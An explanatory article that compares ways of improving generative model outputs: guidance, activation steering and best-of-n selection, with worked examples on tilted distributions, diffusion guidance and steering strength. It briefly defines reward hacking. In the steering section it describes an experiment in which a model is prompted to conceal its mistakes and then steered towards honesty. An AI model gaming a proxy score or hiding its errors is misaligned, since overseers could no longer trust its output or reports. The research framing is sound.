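# Shifting a model's output distribution versus selecting among its samples

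## Two ways to change what a generative model returns

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images, code or other data. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output and returns one drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The *base distribution*, p0, is the set of probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the possible outputs for a given prompt.

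If a generative model's outputs are not good enough, and retraining it is too expensive, or impossible because its maker keeps the weights private, two families of methods remain. A *shifting method* changes the output distribution and then draws from it. Guidance pushes each step of generation towards some condition, activation steering adds a direction to the signals inside the network, and prompt optimization searches for instructions that work better. A *selection method* leaves the model as it is, draws several complete or partial outputs, and decides which to keep. The simplest selection method, best-of-n, draws n answers, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score.

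### How a draw happens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network reads the prompt and everything written so far, and puts out a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again until it draws a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, write as

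p0(y) = p0(y₁) × p0(y₂ | y₁) × … × p0(y_N | y₁, …, y_N−1),

with the prompt behind every term. A token, once drawn, stays. If the third line of a proof is wrong, ordinary sampling carries on from the wrong line.

Most systems expose a setting called the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0 the model always takes the most likely token, as Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) explain in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. Low values favour likely tokens, and high values make the probabilities more even. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes the equivalent operation of raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Two candidate tokens at 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2, but their order never changes. Adjusting the temperature is therefore a small way of shifting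 the output distribution, though it doesn't take into account which outputs are good.

Diffusion models, which produce many of the images people think of as AI art, work differently. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) describe in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training mixes random noise into real images and teaches a network to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and takes 1,000 steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts a fraction of that estimate and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Up to a scaling factor, the negative of the estimate gives the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable, which is why the program subtracts it. The diffusion literature, including *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025), calls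 that direction "the score", which here does not mean a quality rating. In that paper's notation, guidance adds one term to the update at every step.

### Scores, success rates and distances

Improving a model's outputs requires a way to tell good ones from bad. People care about *true quality*, such as whether a proof holds or an answer helps, but establishing it takes independent evidence, which is usually slow to gather. A program can instead use a *proxy score*, r(y), which it can consult thousands of times. This score often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The proxy score occasionally matches true quality closely, as with a proof checker, but usually it does not.

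*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of score matters. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 small problems. One version solved 37.7% of them with a single draw per problem. With 100 draws per problem from the same version, keeping the program with the highest average log-probability per token (in effect, the model's own confidence) raised this to 44.5%, while keeping one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%.

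That last figure is an instance of *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, here with k = 100. If every draw is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is an upper limit on what selection can achieve with k draws, because reaching it requires recognising a correct sample whenever there is one. It also depends on temperature. The best temperature for a smaller Codex model was 0.2 for one draw and 0.8 for a hundred, because drawing a hundred samples helps little if they are nearly identical.

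*Coverage* is how much probability the base distribution already gives to good outputs. (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, instead use the word for the share of problems that at least one sample solves, which is pass@k averaged over problems.) As they note, a model that gives every sequence some probability would solve everything with unlimited samples, but real sampling budgets are finite. On a set of competitive programming problems, drawing 10,000 samples raised the share solved by Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%, while the Pythia models, whose training data held less code, stayed at zero. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, counts a problem as out of reach when 256 draws have at most a 40% chance of containing a correct answer, which means a success rate of at most about 0.2% per draw. The cutoff is a convention, as Zhou says, but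 the order of magnitude is useful.

Poor coverage also makes an imperfect score more dangerous. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any method that only draws outputs and evaluates them, the worst-case loss of true quality grows at least with the square root of the product of the score's mean squared error and a measure of how rare good outputs are under the base model. For example, if one output in a thousand is right, and the checker also lets through one wrong output for every thousand it sees, half of the outputs that pass are wrong.

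The last piece of vocabulary is a distance. *KL divergence* measures how far a new distribution q has moved from the base distribution:

KL(q ‖ p0) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p0(y) ).

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the distribution doesn't change, the divergence is 0 nats. If a model that is right 10% of the time becomes always right, and the relative probabilities of its right answers stay the same, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

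An average measure such as KL divergence can hide good answers that a model rarely produces, and those answers determine how well repeated sampling works. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by how often an answer drawn from a distribution of good answers is at least N times rarer under the model. Up to constant factors, that fraction is how far best-of-N falls short. In the paper's graph-reasoning experiment, KL divergence kept improving over training while coverage could get worse, and for large N coverage predicted pass@N better.

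### What separates the two families

Selection leaves the generator unchanged, but like shifting, it changes the distribution of returned outputs. If you run best-of-n a thousand times on one prompt and tally the results, they follow a distribution different from p0. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the methods it studies as transformations of the base distribution into another one, with n as the adjustable parameter.

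One difference is that shifting acts before or during sampling, whereas selection acts on what the model has already drawn. Particle methods make this distinction slightly less clear because they copy and discard partial outputs during generation, but they too can only select from what the model proposes.

The methods also require different levels of access to the model. Best-of-n only requires drawing outputs and scoring them. Faria and Smith's Markov chain method, which repeatedly redraws the tail of an answer and decides whether to keep the new version, also needs only samples and scores, so it would work on a closed commercial model. Guidance has to read and alter the model's prediction at every step. Activation steering has to change the network's internal activations, which in practice requires having the weights. Prompt optimization is the exception among shifting methods because it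 only requires the ability to change the prompt.

The two methods also differ in which outputs they can realistically return. Best-of-n can only return one of its n draws, so it returns an output with base probability p with probability at most n × p, however high the output's score. If p is one in a million and n is 100, that is at most one in ten thousand. Shifting the distribution avoids this limit because it can raise p itself. For example, an instruction to answer in Latin makes Latin answers routine, even if the model would almost never have written one in reply to the bare question. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the Latin answer was always possible, since a softmax gives some probability to every allowed sequence. But drawing enough samples to get one would have cost more than anyone would pay.

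Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that this matters on real tasks, which makes the effect plausible but leaves its size uncertain. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model thirty competition mathematics problems and increased the number of draws per problem from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature. The extra draws solved no new problems once they excluded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Spreading the draws over a range of temperatures did solve more, but the gain of 6.67 percentage points amounts to only two problems. In their worked example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 draws at one temperature and never at another. A success rate of 2 in 1,024 would give no successes in 1,024 draws about one time in seven by chance.

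### The tilted distribution

If the aim is a higher score without straying far from the base model, there is a best answer on paper. Reweight every output by the exponential of its score:

p(y) = p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp(λ r(y)).

This is the *tilted distribution*. At λ = 0 it is the base distribution, and as λ grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. Khalaf and colleagues start from the problem that it solves, which is to find the distribution q with the largest value of

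(expected score under q) − KL(q ‖ p0) / λ.

Writing out the definitions shows that this quantity equals (ln Z − KL(q ‖ p)) / λ, where p is the tilted distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the quantity is largest when q = p. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the original model has a higher expected score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots towards a reward model, commonly changes the model's weights to approach this same distribution.

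Sampling from this distribution is hard. Z sums over all possible outputs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Generating one token at a time does not help. To pick the next token correctly, the program would have to multiply each candidate's base probability by the average of exp(λ r) over everything the model might write after it, and the score typically exists only for finished texts. Comparing two finished outputs is still easy because Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, and Markov chain methods rely on this.

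### A model that is right one time in ten

Take a model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a perfect score: r = 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one. The tilted distribution then has a closed form, which Zhou also gives. The chance of a right answer becomes

p e^λ / (p e^λ + 1 − p).

Setting λ = ln 9 multiplies the weight of right answers by nine. If p = 0.1, one draw from the new distribution is right with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats.

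Best-of-7 leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of seven draws. All seven are wrong with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%, so it returns a right answer 52% of the time, using seven draws instead of one. All right answers have the same score, and so do all wrong answers, so best-of-7 preserves the base model's proportions within each group. It therefore produces exactly a tilted distribution, with λ of about 2.28, slightly above ln 9 (about 2.20), and a KL divergence of 0.56 nats from the base model.

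With such a score, exact tilting and selection reach the same kind of distribution and differ only in price. The price depends heavily on coverage. If the model is right one time in a thousand, a tilt with λ = ln 999 still gives 50% in one draw, at 2.8 nats, while best-of-n needs 693 draws. (Anyone with a perfect checker would in practice keep drawing until something passed, which takes ten draws on average in the first case and a thousand in the second.)

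The single draw in this comparison is notional, since sampling from the tilted distribution takes extra computation. Real shifting methods target a distribution near the tilted one but end up sampling from a different one. Jiao and colleagues still list as an open question what distribution the most common form of guidance samples from. Faria and Smith point out a different problem with best-of-n, which is that its target moves further towards the highest-scoring outputs as n grows, and most scores are imperfect. Two methods can raise the same score by the same amount and still return very different outputs, so comparing them takes four more measures. *Diversity* is the range of different outputs that a method still returns. *Calibration* is whether the model's probabilities still match how often it is right. *Compute* is the processing the method uses for each output it returns, including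 any preparation beforehand. *Reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking or over-optimization, is a rise in the proxy score that comes from the score's own errors while true quality stalls or falls.

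## Guidance: pushing each generation step towards a condition or a reward

Guidance changes every step of generation so that the output fits a condition, such as a caption or a class label, or gets a higher reward. It comes from image generation, where classifier-free guidance is now the default way to make diffusion models follow a condition (Jiang and Ma, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, 2026).

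Guidance exaggerates the effect of the condition to compensate for the poor results of ordinary sampling. In principle it should be unnecessary, because a model trained with captions can also take one at inference, and ordinary sampling should then produce matching pictures. But Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, describe the results of ordinary sampling as often incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt, even with large models, for reasons that remain unclear.

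### Classifier guidance

Write x for the noisy picture at some step, c for the condition, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the picture. Bayes' rule gives ∇log p(x | c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c | x). An unconditional diffusion model already estimates ∇log p(x), and an image classifier can supply ∇log p(c | x). Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, multiply the classifier's part by a constant, the *guidance weight* w:

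guided score = ∇log p(x) + w ∇log p(c | x).

Each step of their sampler then goes as follows.

1. The diffusion model reads the noisy picture and proposes a bell curve for the next, slightly cleaner one, with mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. A classifier that has learned to label noisy pictures computes the log-probability of the wanted class, and backpropagation gives its gradient g with respect to the pixels.
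3. The program draws the next picture from a bell curve with the same covariance and mean μ + wΣg.

The shift by wΣg is an approximation that treats log p(c | x) as a straight line over one small step, which it nearly is. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves the curve without changing its shape.

At w = 1 this is ordinary conditional sampling, and it worked badly. The classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the wanted class, but they didn't look like that class. Larger weights raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the pictures match the class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raising w from 1 to 10 cut the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 33.0 to 12.0. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. Dhariwal and Nichol also guided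 a model that already took the label as input. Its FID fell from 10.9 without guidance to 4.6 at w = 2, then rose to 9.1 at w = 11, because larger weights reduce variety, which FID also penalizes.

### Classifier-free guidance

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) wanted to guide generation without a classifier. A classifier used for guidance has to work on noisy images, which rules out most existing classifiers. Following its gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, so some of the improvement on classifier-based quality measures might come from fooling a classifier.

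Their solution gets the classifier's gradient from the generative model. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so ∇log p(c | x) is the conditional score minus the unconditional one. Substituting this into the formula above gives

guided score = w ∇log p(x | c) + (1 − w) ∇log p(x).

One network can learn both scores. During training, the program replaces the condition with a blank in a randomly chosen fraction of cases. At each sampling step, it runs the network once with the condition and once with the blank, then combines the two noise predictions in the same proportions. At w = 3, the result is three times the conditional prediction minus twice the unconditional one, which lies well beyond both predictions. (Ho and Salimans start their scale at zero, so their w is one lower.) They also point out that the difference between two learned scores need not be the gradient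 of any classifier.

The formula has spread with little change. *Generative Models* (2026) lists it as a standard component of the best diffusion and flow-matching models. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data, so guidance mixes velocities instead of scores. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives the same mixture for models that produce text by denoising, using token log-probabilities.

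### Overshoot in a Gaussian example

At any single noise level, the guided score is exactly the score of the sharpened product p(x | c)^w p(x)^(1−w). Up to a constant, this product equals p(x | c) exp((w − 1) log p(c | x)), which is the tilted distribution with λ = w − 1 and log p(c | x) as the proxy score. If guided samplers drew from this product, they would achieve the best possible tradeoff between fitting the condition and staying close to the base model.

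Suppose each "picture" is a single number. It follows a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1 under the condition, and one with mean 0 and variance 4 without it. Raising a Gaussian to a power multiplies its precision (one over the variance) by that power, and multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions. With w = 3, the product therefore has precision 3 × 1 − 2 × ¼ = 2.5, which gives a variance of 0.4. Its mean is 3 × 2 / 2.5 = 2.4. The samples have a higher mean than the 2 that the condition alone gives, and they vary less.

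The overshoot happens because the value that gives the strongest evidence for the condition lies beyond the most typical value under it. The ratio p(x | c) / p(x) peaks at x = 2.67, rather than near 2, because values near 2 are already fairly common under the unconditional distribution. Raising w moves the product's mean towards 2.67 but never past it.

### Why a guided sampler misses the product

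Real samplers go past it. Bradley and Nakkiran solved the guided equations exactly for Gaussians with equal means, and the same calculation works here. The table gives the results at w = 3 and their KL divergence from the conditional distribution, which is the base distribution in this case.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, no guidance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
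| Sharpened product | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Guided sampler that adds fresh noise at each step | 2.63 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Guided deterministic sampler | 3 | 0.06 | 1.42 |

The deterministic sampler, which starts from random noise and adds no more, ends up nearly six times as far from the base distribution as the product is.

The reason is that adding noise and taking powers do not commute. To sample the product properly, a diffusion model would need the scores of the product after adding noise to it. With noise of variance t, that is a Gaussian with mean 2.4 and variance 0.4 + t, whose score always points towards 2.4. Guidance instead adds noise to the two distributions separately and then combines their scores:

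guided score = −3(x − 2) / (1 + t) + 2x / (4 + t).

Setting this to zero gives the point the sampler moves towards. That point is 6, or w times the condition's mean, when the noise is very heavy, and 2.4 when almost no noise is left. In its early steps, the sampler therefore moves towards a value that the conditional model would almost never produce. The centre of the deterministic samples follows 6(2 + t) / (4 + t), which falls from 6 to 3 as the noise disappears. It doesn't reach 2.4 because the correction comes too late.

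Jiang and Ma derived the general formula in August 2026. It answers a question that Bradley and Nakkiran had left open, though only for the deterministic sampler. The distribution of its outputs is proportional to

p(x | c)^w p(x)^(1−w) × exp( −½ w(w − 1) ∫ g²(t) ‖∇log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖² dt ),

where x_t is the path that the sampler followed to reach x, p_t is the distribution at time t of the noising process, and g²(t) is the rate at which that process adds noise. In words, take an output, trace its path back to pure noise, and add up how strongly the conditional and unconditional scores disagreed along the way. The more they disagreed, the less likely the output is, compared with the product. The correction disappears at w = 1, and it makes no difference if the disagreement is the same on every path. In the Gaussian example it amounts to multiplying the product by another bell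 curve with precision 13.5, centred near 3.1. Together with the product's 2.5 that makes 16, hence the variance of 1/16 in the table.

To test the formula, Jiang and Ma placed ten possible outputs on a circle and made four neighbouring ones twice as likely under the condition as the other six. The sharpened product would keep those four equally likely at any w, but at w = 9 the sampler returned the least common of the four a tenth as often as the most common. The formula predicted the output frequencies in 200,000 samples to within about 2% in total variation distance.

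These results assume exact scores, which no trained network has, and using the formula requires tracing a path for each output. Bradley and Nakkiran describe the sampler that adds fresh noise differently. In the limit of tiny steps, each guided step equals an ordinary conditional denoising step followed by one noisy step towards a sharpened product. That product is defined at the current noise level, with 2w − 1 in place of w. One noisy step per noise level is too few to reach it.

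### Three stages, and when to guide

*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that guidance makes outputs easier to classify and less varied when the data in each class form a single Gaussian cluster. But most prompts allow several quite different kinds of picture. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) therefore models the conditional distribution as a mixture of several clusters, or modes, and follows the deterministic sampler from noise to finished picture.

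Early on, the noise hides the separate modes, and the conditional score reflects only their weighted average. Guidance pulls every sample towards w times that average, just as it pulled samples towards 6 in the Gaussian example. As the noise falls, the modes separate and each sample moves towards one of them. For two modes, Jin and colleagues prove that samples within a certain region still reach the weaker one, and that this region does not depend on w. But the early shift has already moved most samples out of that region, so few of them reach the weaker mode. In the last stage, guidance strengthens the pull towards the centre of each mode. Samples that started close together end up closer than they would without guidance, and fine detail becomes uniform.

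If this is right, strong guidance should remove whole kinds of picture when applied early and reduce variation in detail when applied late. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", high early weights gave mostly the same big windows and cool colours, while low early weights gave more varied rooms. To test the late stage, Jin and colleagues started from identical noise and added small random changes halfway through. Switching to a high weight late reduced the mean squared difference between the resulting pictures from 0.0103 to 0.0025. Each comparison shows a single prompt, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, reach a compatible conclusion by other means, showing that the term that improves the fit to the condition also displaces samples and squeezes them together wherever the condition narrows the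 possible outputs.

The obvious remedy is a *guidance schedule* that keeps w low at the start and end and high in the middle. Jin and colleagues use one that rises and falls in straight lines. Jiang and Ma arrive at a similar shape from their formula, in which the noise rate multiplies w − 1. In a standard setup that rate varies from 0.1 to 20, so a constant w counts about 200 times as much at the noisy end as at the clean end. Their schedule is

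w(t) = 1 + C (w̄ − 1) (1 − ᾱ) √ᾱ / β(t).

Here w̄ is the nominal weight, β(t) the noise rate, and ᾱ the share of the picture's variance that is signal. C keeps the total amount of guidance the same as under a constant w̄. Dividing by β(t) evens out the guidance across steps, and √ᾱ reduces it while the picture is nearly all noise. The factor 1 − ᾱ reduces it near the end, where small errors in the network's noise prediction become large errors in the score.

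Schedules mostly limit the harm from setting w too high, and they improve only slightly on a well-chosen constant weight. At w = 9 and ten network evaluations per picture, Jin and colleagues' schedule raised the average ImageReward (a reward model's prediction of human preference) from 0.22 to 0.93. But constant guidance scored 0.89 at w = 3, and the schedule's best score at any weight was 0.95. Jiang and Ma's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, show the same pattern. At w = 23 their schedule raised ImageReward from −0.33 to 0.03, while the best constant weight gave −0.03 and an almost identical best FID.

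A schedule also applies the same weights to every picture, and people have to tune it by hand for each model, as *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) points out. The paper's method learns weights that depend on the condition as well as the step. Peng and Ma instead cap the distance of the guided prediction of the finished picture from the origin at a multiple of the conditional prediction's distance. In the Gaussian example, a cap of 1.5 times would hold the early aim to 3 instead of 6, the same as using w = 1.5 at that point. The full weight would return once it no longer exceeded the cap.

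### Following the gradient of a reward

Classifier guidance can be adapted to any differentiable reward r(x) by replacing w log p(c | x) with λ r(x). This gives *reward-gradient guidance*, which aims to sample from the tilted distribution. A reward model is meant to score finished pictures, but the sampler only has a noisy one. The usual shortcut is to have the network predict the finished picture and score that prediction with the reward model. Backpropagation through both networks then gives the gradient with respect to the noisy picture, and the program shifts the step by λΣ times that gradient.

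The exact correction would be ∇log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | x], an average over all the finished pictures x₀ that the noisy one could still become. The shortcut instead scores only the average of those pictures. For example, if the base distribution is the conditional Gaussian from before, with mean 2 and variance 1, and the reward is −(x − 4)²/2 with λ = 1, then the tilted distribution has mean 3 and variance 0.5. The deterministic sampler with the shortcut gives mean 3.45 and variance 0.37. So reward gradients can also overshoot the target mean and bunch samples too tightly, even with a perfect reward and an exact diffusion model. If the reward is flawed, its gradient can also steer samples towards its errors.

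### Guidance in language models

A model that writes token by token can apply the classifier-free formula to its next-token probabilities. It runs once with the prompt and once without it, or with a *negative prompt* describing what to avoid. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, write the rule as

log p̂(token) = w log p(token | prompt) + (1 − w) log p(token | negative prompt),

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Both terms also depend on the text so far. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 55% and 45% with the prompt, and 80% and 20% without it. At w = 1.5 they become 40% and 60%. Temperature could never do this, because it keeps the order of the tokens. Guidance promotes the token that the prompt made more likely.

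Classifier-free guidance matters a great deal for models that generate images token by token. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) found that always taking the most likely token from the conditional prediction gives pictures of nearly a single colour. The highest conditional logits are largely the same as the unconditional ones, so subtracting the unconditional part brings out what the prompt contributes. Such guidance is not widely used for text, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). Yang and colleagues say this is because language models are not trained on a blank condition, which makes the unconditional prediction unreliable, and because running the model a second time to get that prediction takes more computation and memory.

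*Reward-guided decoding* is the token-level version of guidance towards a reward. At each step it samples from

p0(token | text so far) × exp(β V(text so far + token)),

again rescaled, where V is a value model's estimate of the reward that the finished answer will earn and β plays the role of λ. The value model replaces the average over every possible continuation, which made exact tilting impractical. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, train theirs on complete answers, so that its estimates along an answer average out to the answer's reward. To save time, it scores only the likeliest few candidates for each token.

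In February 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that guiding every token is unnecessary and often harmful. They applied the value model only where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy, meaning it spread probability over several candidates. Results usually peaked when they guided 20% to 80% of tokens, and guiding about 20% was often enough to match best-of-8. Guiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. With 20% to 40% of tokens guided, Qwen3 models without instruction training matched the instruction-trained versions on most of the benchmarks.

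This is to be expected, because guidance changes little at tokens where the model is confident, unless it is strong enough to force in a word that the model gives a very low probability. If two tokens are equally likely, an advantage of 1 in βV changes their probabilities to 73% and 27%. If the model is 99% sure of one of them, the same advantage raises the other only from 1% to 2.7%.

"A few tokens" still means at least one in five here. Hu and colleagues also judge quality mainly with a reward model from the same Skywork family as the one that supplied the training signal, although GPT-4o gave similar rankings in the settings they rechecked. Yang and colleagues' results with prompt-based guidance are useful support because they come mostly from questions with checkable answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 79.4 across their benchmarks both without guidance and with guidance at every token, and 82.8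 with guidance at the most uncertain 30% of tokens. They picked that cutoff on the same benchmarks, which inflates the 82.8 somewhat, but all five cutoffs they tried beat the unguided model. For Qwen3-32B, guiding every token lowered the average from 88.7 to 86.0, while guiding 13% of them raised it to 89.7.

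## Activation steering: adding a direction inside the network

Activation steering adds a fixed direction, such as one associated with honesty, to the numbers inside a network while it is computing its predictions. The model then generates text as usual. Guidance, by contrast, changes the predictions after they come out of the network.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes it through a stack of layers. These numbers are the token's *activations*. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the list instead of replacing it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer on the activation h of token i as

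h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ), and then hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ).

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network, then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the program rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token to get the logits.

Steering relies on the hypothesis that networks represent many high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If a direction represents joy, adding it to the model's activations should make the text more joyful.

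### Building a steering vector

The common recipe is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, carry it out as follows.

1. A model generates 500 responses under a system prompt that asks for the concept, and 500 more that either express the opposite or come from an empty prompt.
2. The program runs all of them through the model it will steer, records the residual stream at one layer, and averages it over the tokens of each response.
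3. It subtracts the mean of the second group from the mean of the first. The result is the *steering vector*, v.
4. At generation time it replaces h with h + s·v at that layer, for a chosen set of tokens. The multiplier s is the *steering strength*.

Averaging removes random variation between responses, but features that happen to accompany the concept, such as a topic or a typical length, end up in the steering vector too.

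The choice of layer matters a lot, and nobody has a formula for it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried every layer of two models in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The best layers were 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, so each new model needs its own search. They built their vectors from only 50 scenarios per trait, using a classifier that separates the two groups. On Llama, the classifier gave nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

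### How one addition changes the output

In the simplest case, we add s·v to the activation after the last layer and ignore any rescaling before the output matrix. This adds s·u to a token's logit, where u is the dot product of v and that token's row in the output matrix. It therefore multiplies the token's probability by exp(s·u), before all the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse an idealized model of this kind that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, u is, up to a constant, the token's average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. Steering therefore looks much like guidance with a negative prompt, except that steering uses an average contrast fixed in advance, while guidance recomputes the contrast for the current text.

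Suppose that three words could come next, with u equal to 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength s | "ordinary" (u = 0) | "nice" (u = 2) | "ecstatic" (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

A word gains probability only while its u is above the current average. That average rises with s, so "nice" first gains probability and then loses it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token does this except those with the highest or lowest u, and they observed the same rise and fall in experiments on eleven language models. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve, though in some real models punctuation dominated the output at certain strengths and the curve lost this shape.

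An addition in a middle layer can affect the output in more ways. The residual stream carries it to the final layer, but every later layer also takes it as input and changes its own output, so the logits no longer change in proportion to s. The addition also affects later tokens through attention, which compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to set how much of that earlier token's value to add. A steered token's keys and values are computed from its altered activation, so steering changes both how much attention the token gets and what it contributes. If the altered probabilities lead to a different word, that word becomes context for the rest of the text.

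Results from Herbster and colleagues suggest that the route through attention is important. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to conceal its mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. Steering every token, including the prompt's, raised a judge model's honesty rating from 24 to 75 out of 100, while steering only the generated tokens raised it to 38. Much of the benefit probably comes from weakening the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

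Zhu and Zhu prove a related result about a single attention head. Under certain conditions, changing one existing token while the rest of the context stays fixed can have exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a token to the prompt. The result does not extend to a whole network, but it makes the lasting effect of a brief push less surprising.

### A strength instead of a target

A score and a value of λ define a tilted distribution before anyone draws a sample. With steering, the user sets s without specifying a target distribution, then generates text to find out what distribution resulted.

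The steered distribution is still well defined. The program can compute the steered probability of any text token by token, and can therefore estimate the KL divergence from the base model. The steered distribution is also a tilted distribution with λ = 1, where the score is the log of the ratio between steered and base probabilities. But nobody chose that score, and it may be high for unwanted outputs.

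The same strength s can also produce pushes of different sizes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales the push with the typical size of the activations at the chosen layer, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard two layers later, and the text lost coherence. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) expresses s as a fraction of each activation's length. This makes settings easier to transfer between models, but the layer-24 result suggests that equal fractions can still have very different effects.

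In practice, people search for a good steering strength, s. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest s at which the output has not yet degenerated, then choosing the strength below it that produces the most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a limit. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. In their theory, the rise is proportional to s² for small s, so doubling a small s quadruples the rise. The theory assumes that the unsteered model already predicts its data perfectly, which makes some rise inevitable. Cross-entropy also rose in the real models, which were tested on a million tokens of web text.

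### Steering compared with prompting

A user who wants joyful text can also ask for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the models answered ten ordinary instructions, with either a steering method or a prompt used to bring the concept into the answers. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on each of presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each steering method and concept, *AxBench* used half of the instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other half for testing.

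| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by gradient descent | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many directions that people hope to interpret one by one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the directions, these came close to LoRA on the benchmark, though LoRA is well behind prompting.

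The difference of means did very badly at steering, even though it was among the best methods in AxBench for detecting concepts. It gave a text containing the concept a higher detection score than one without it about 94% of the time. So a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but poor for making the model write about it. The difference of means scored 0.24 for steering on both the smaller and the larger Gemma, while prompting improved from about 0.71 to 1.07.

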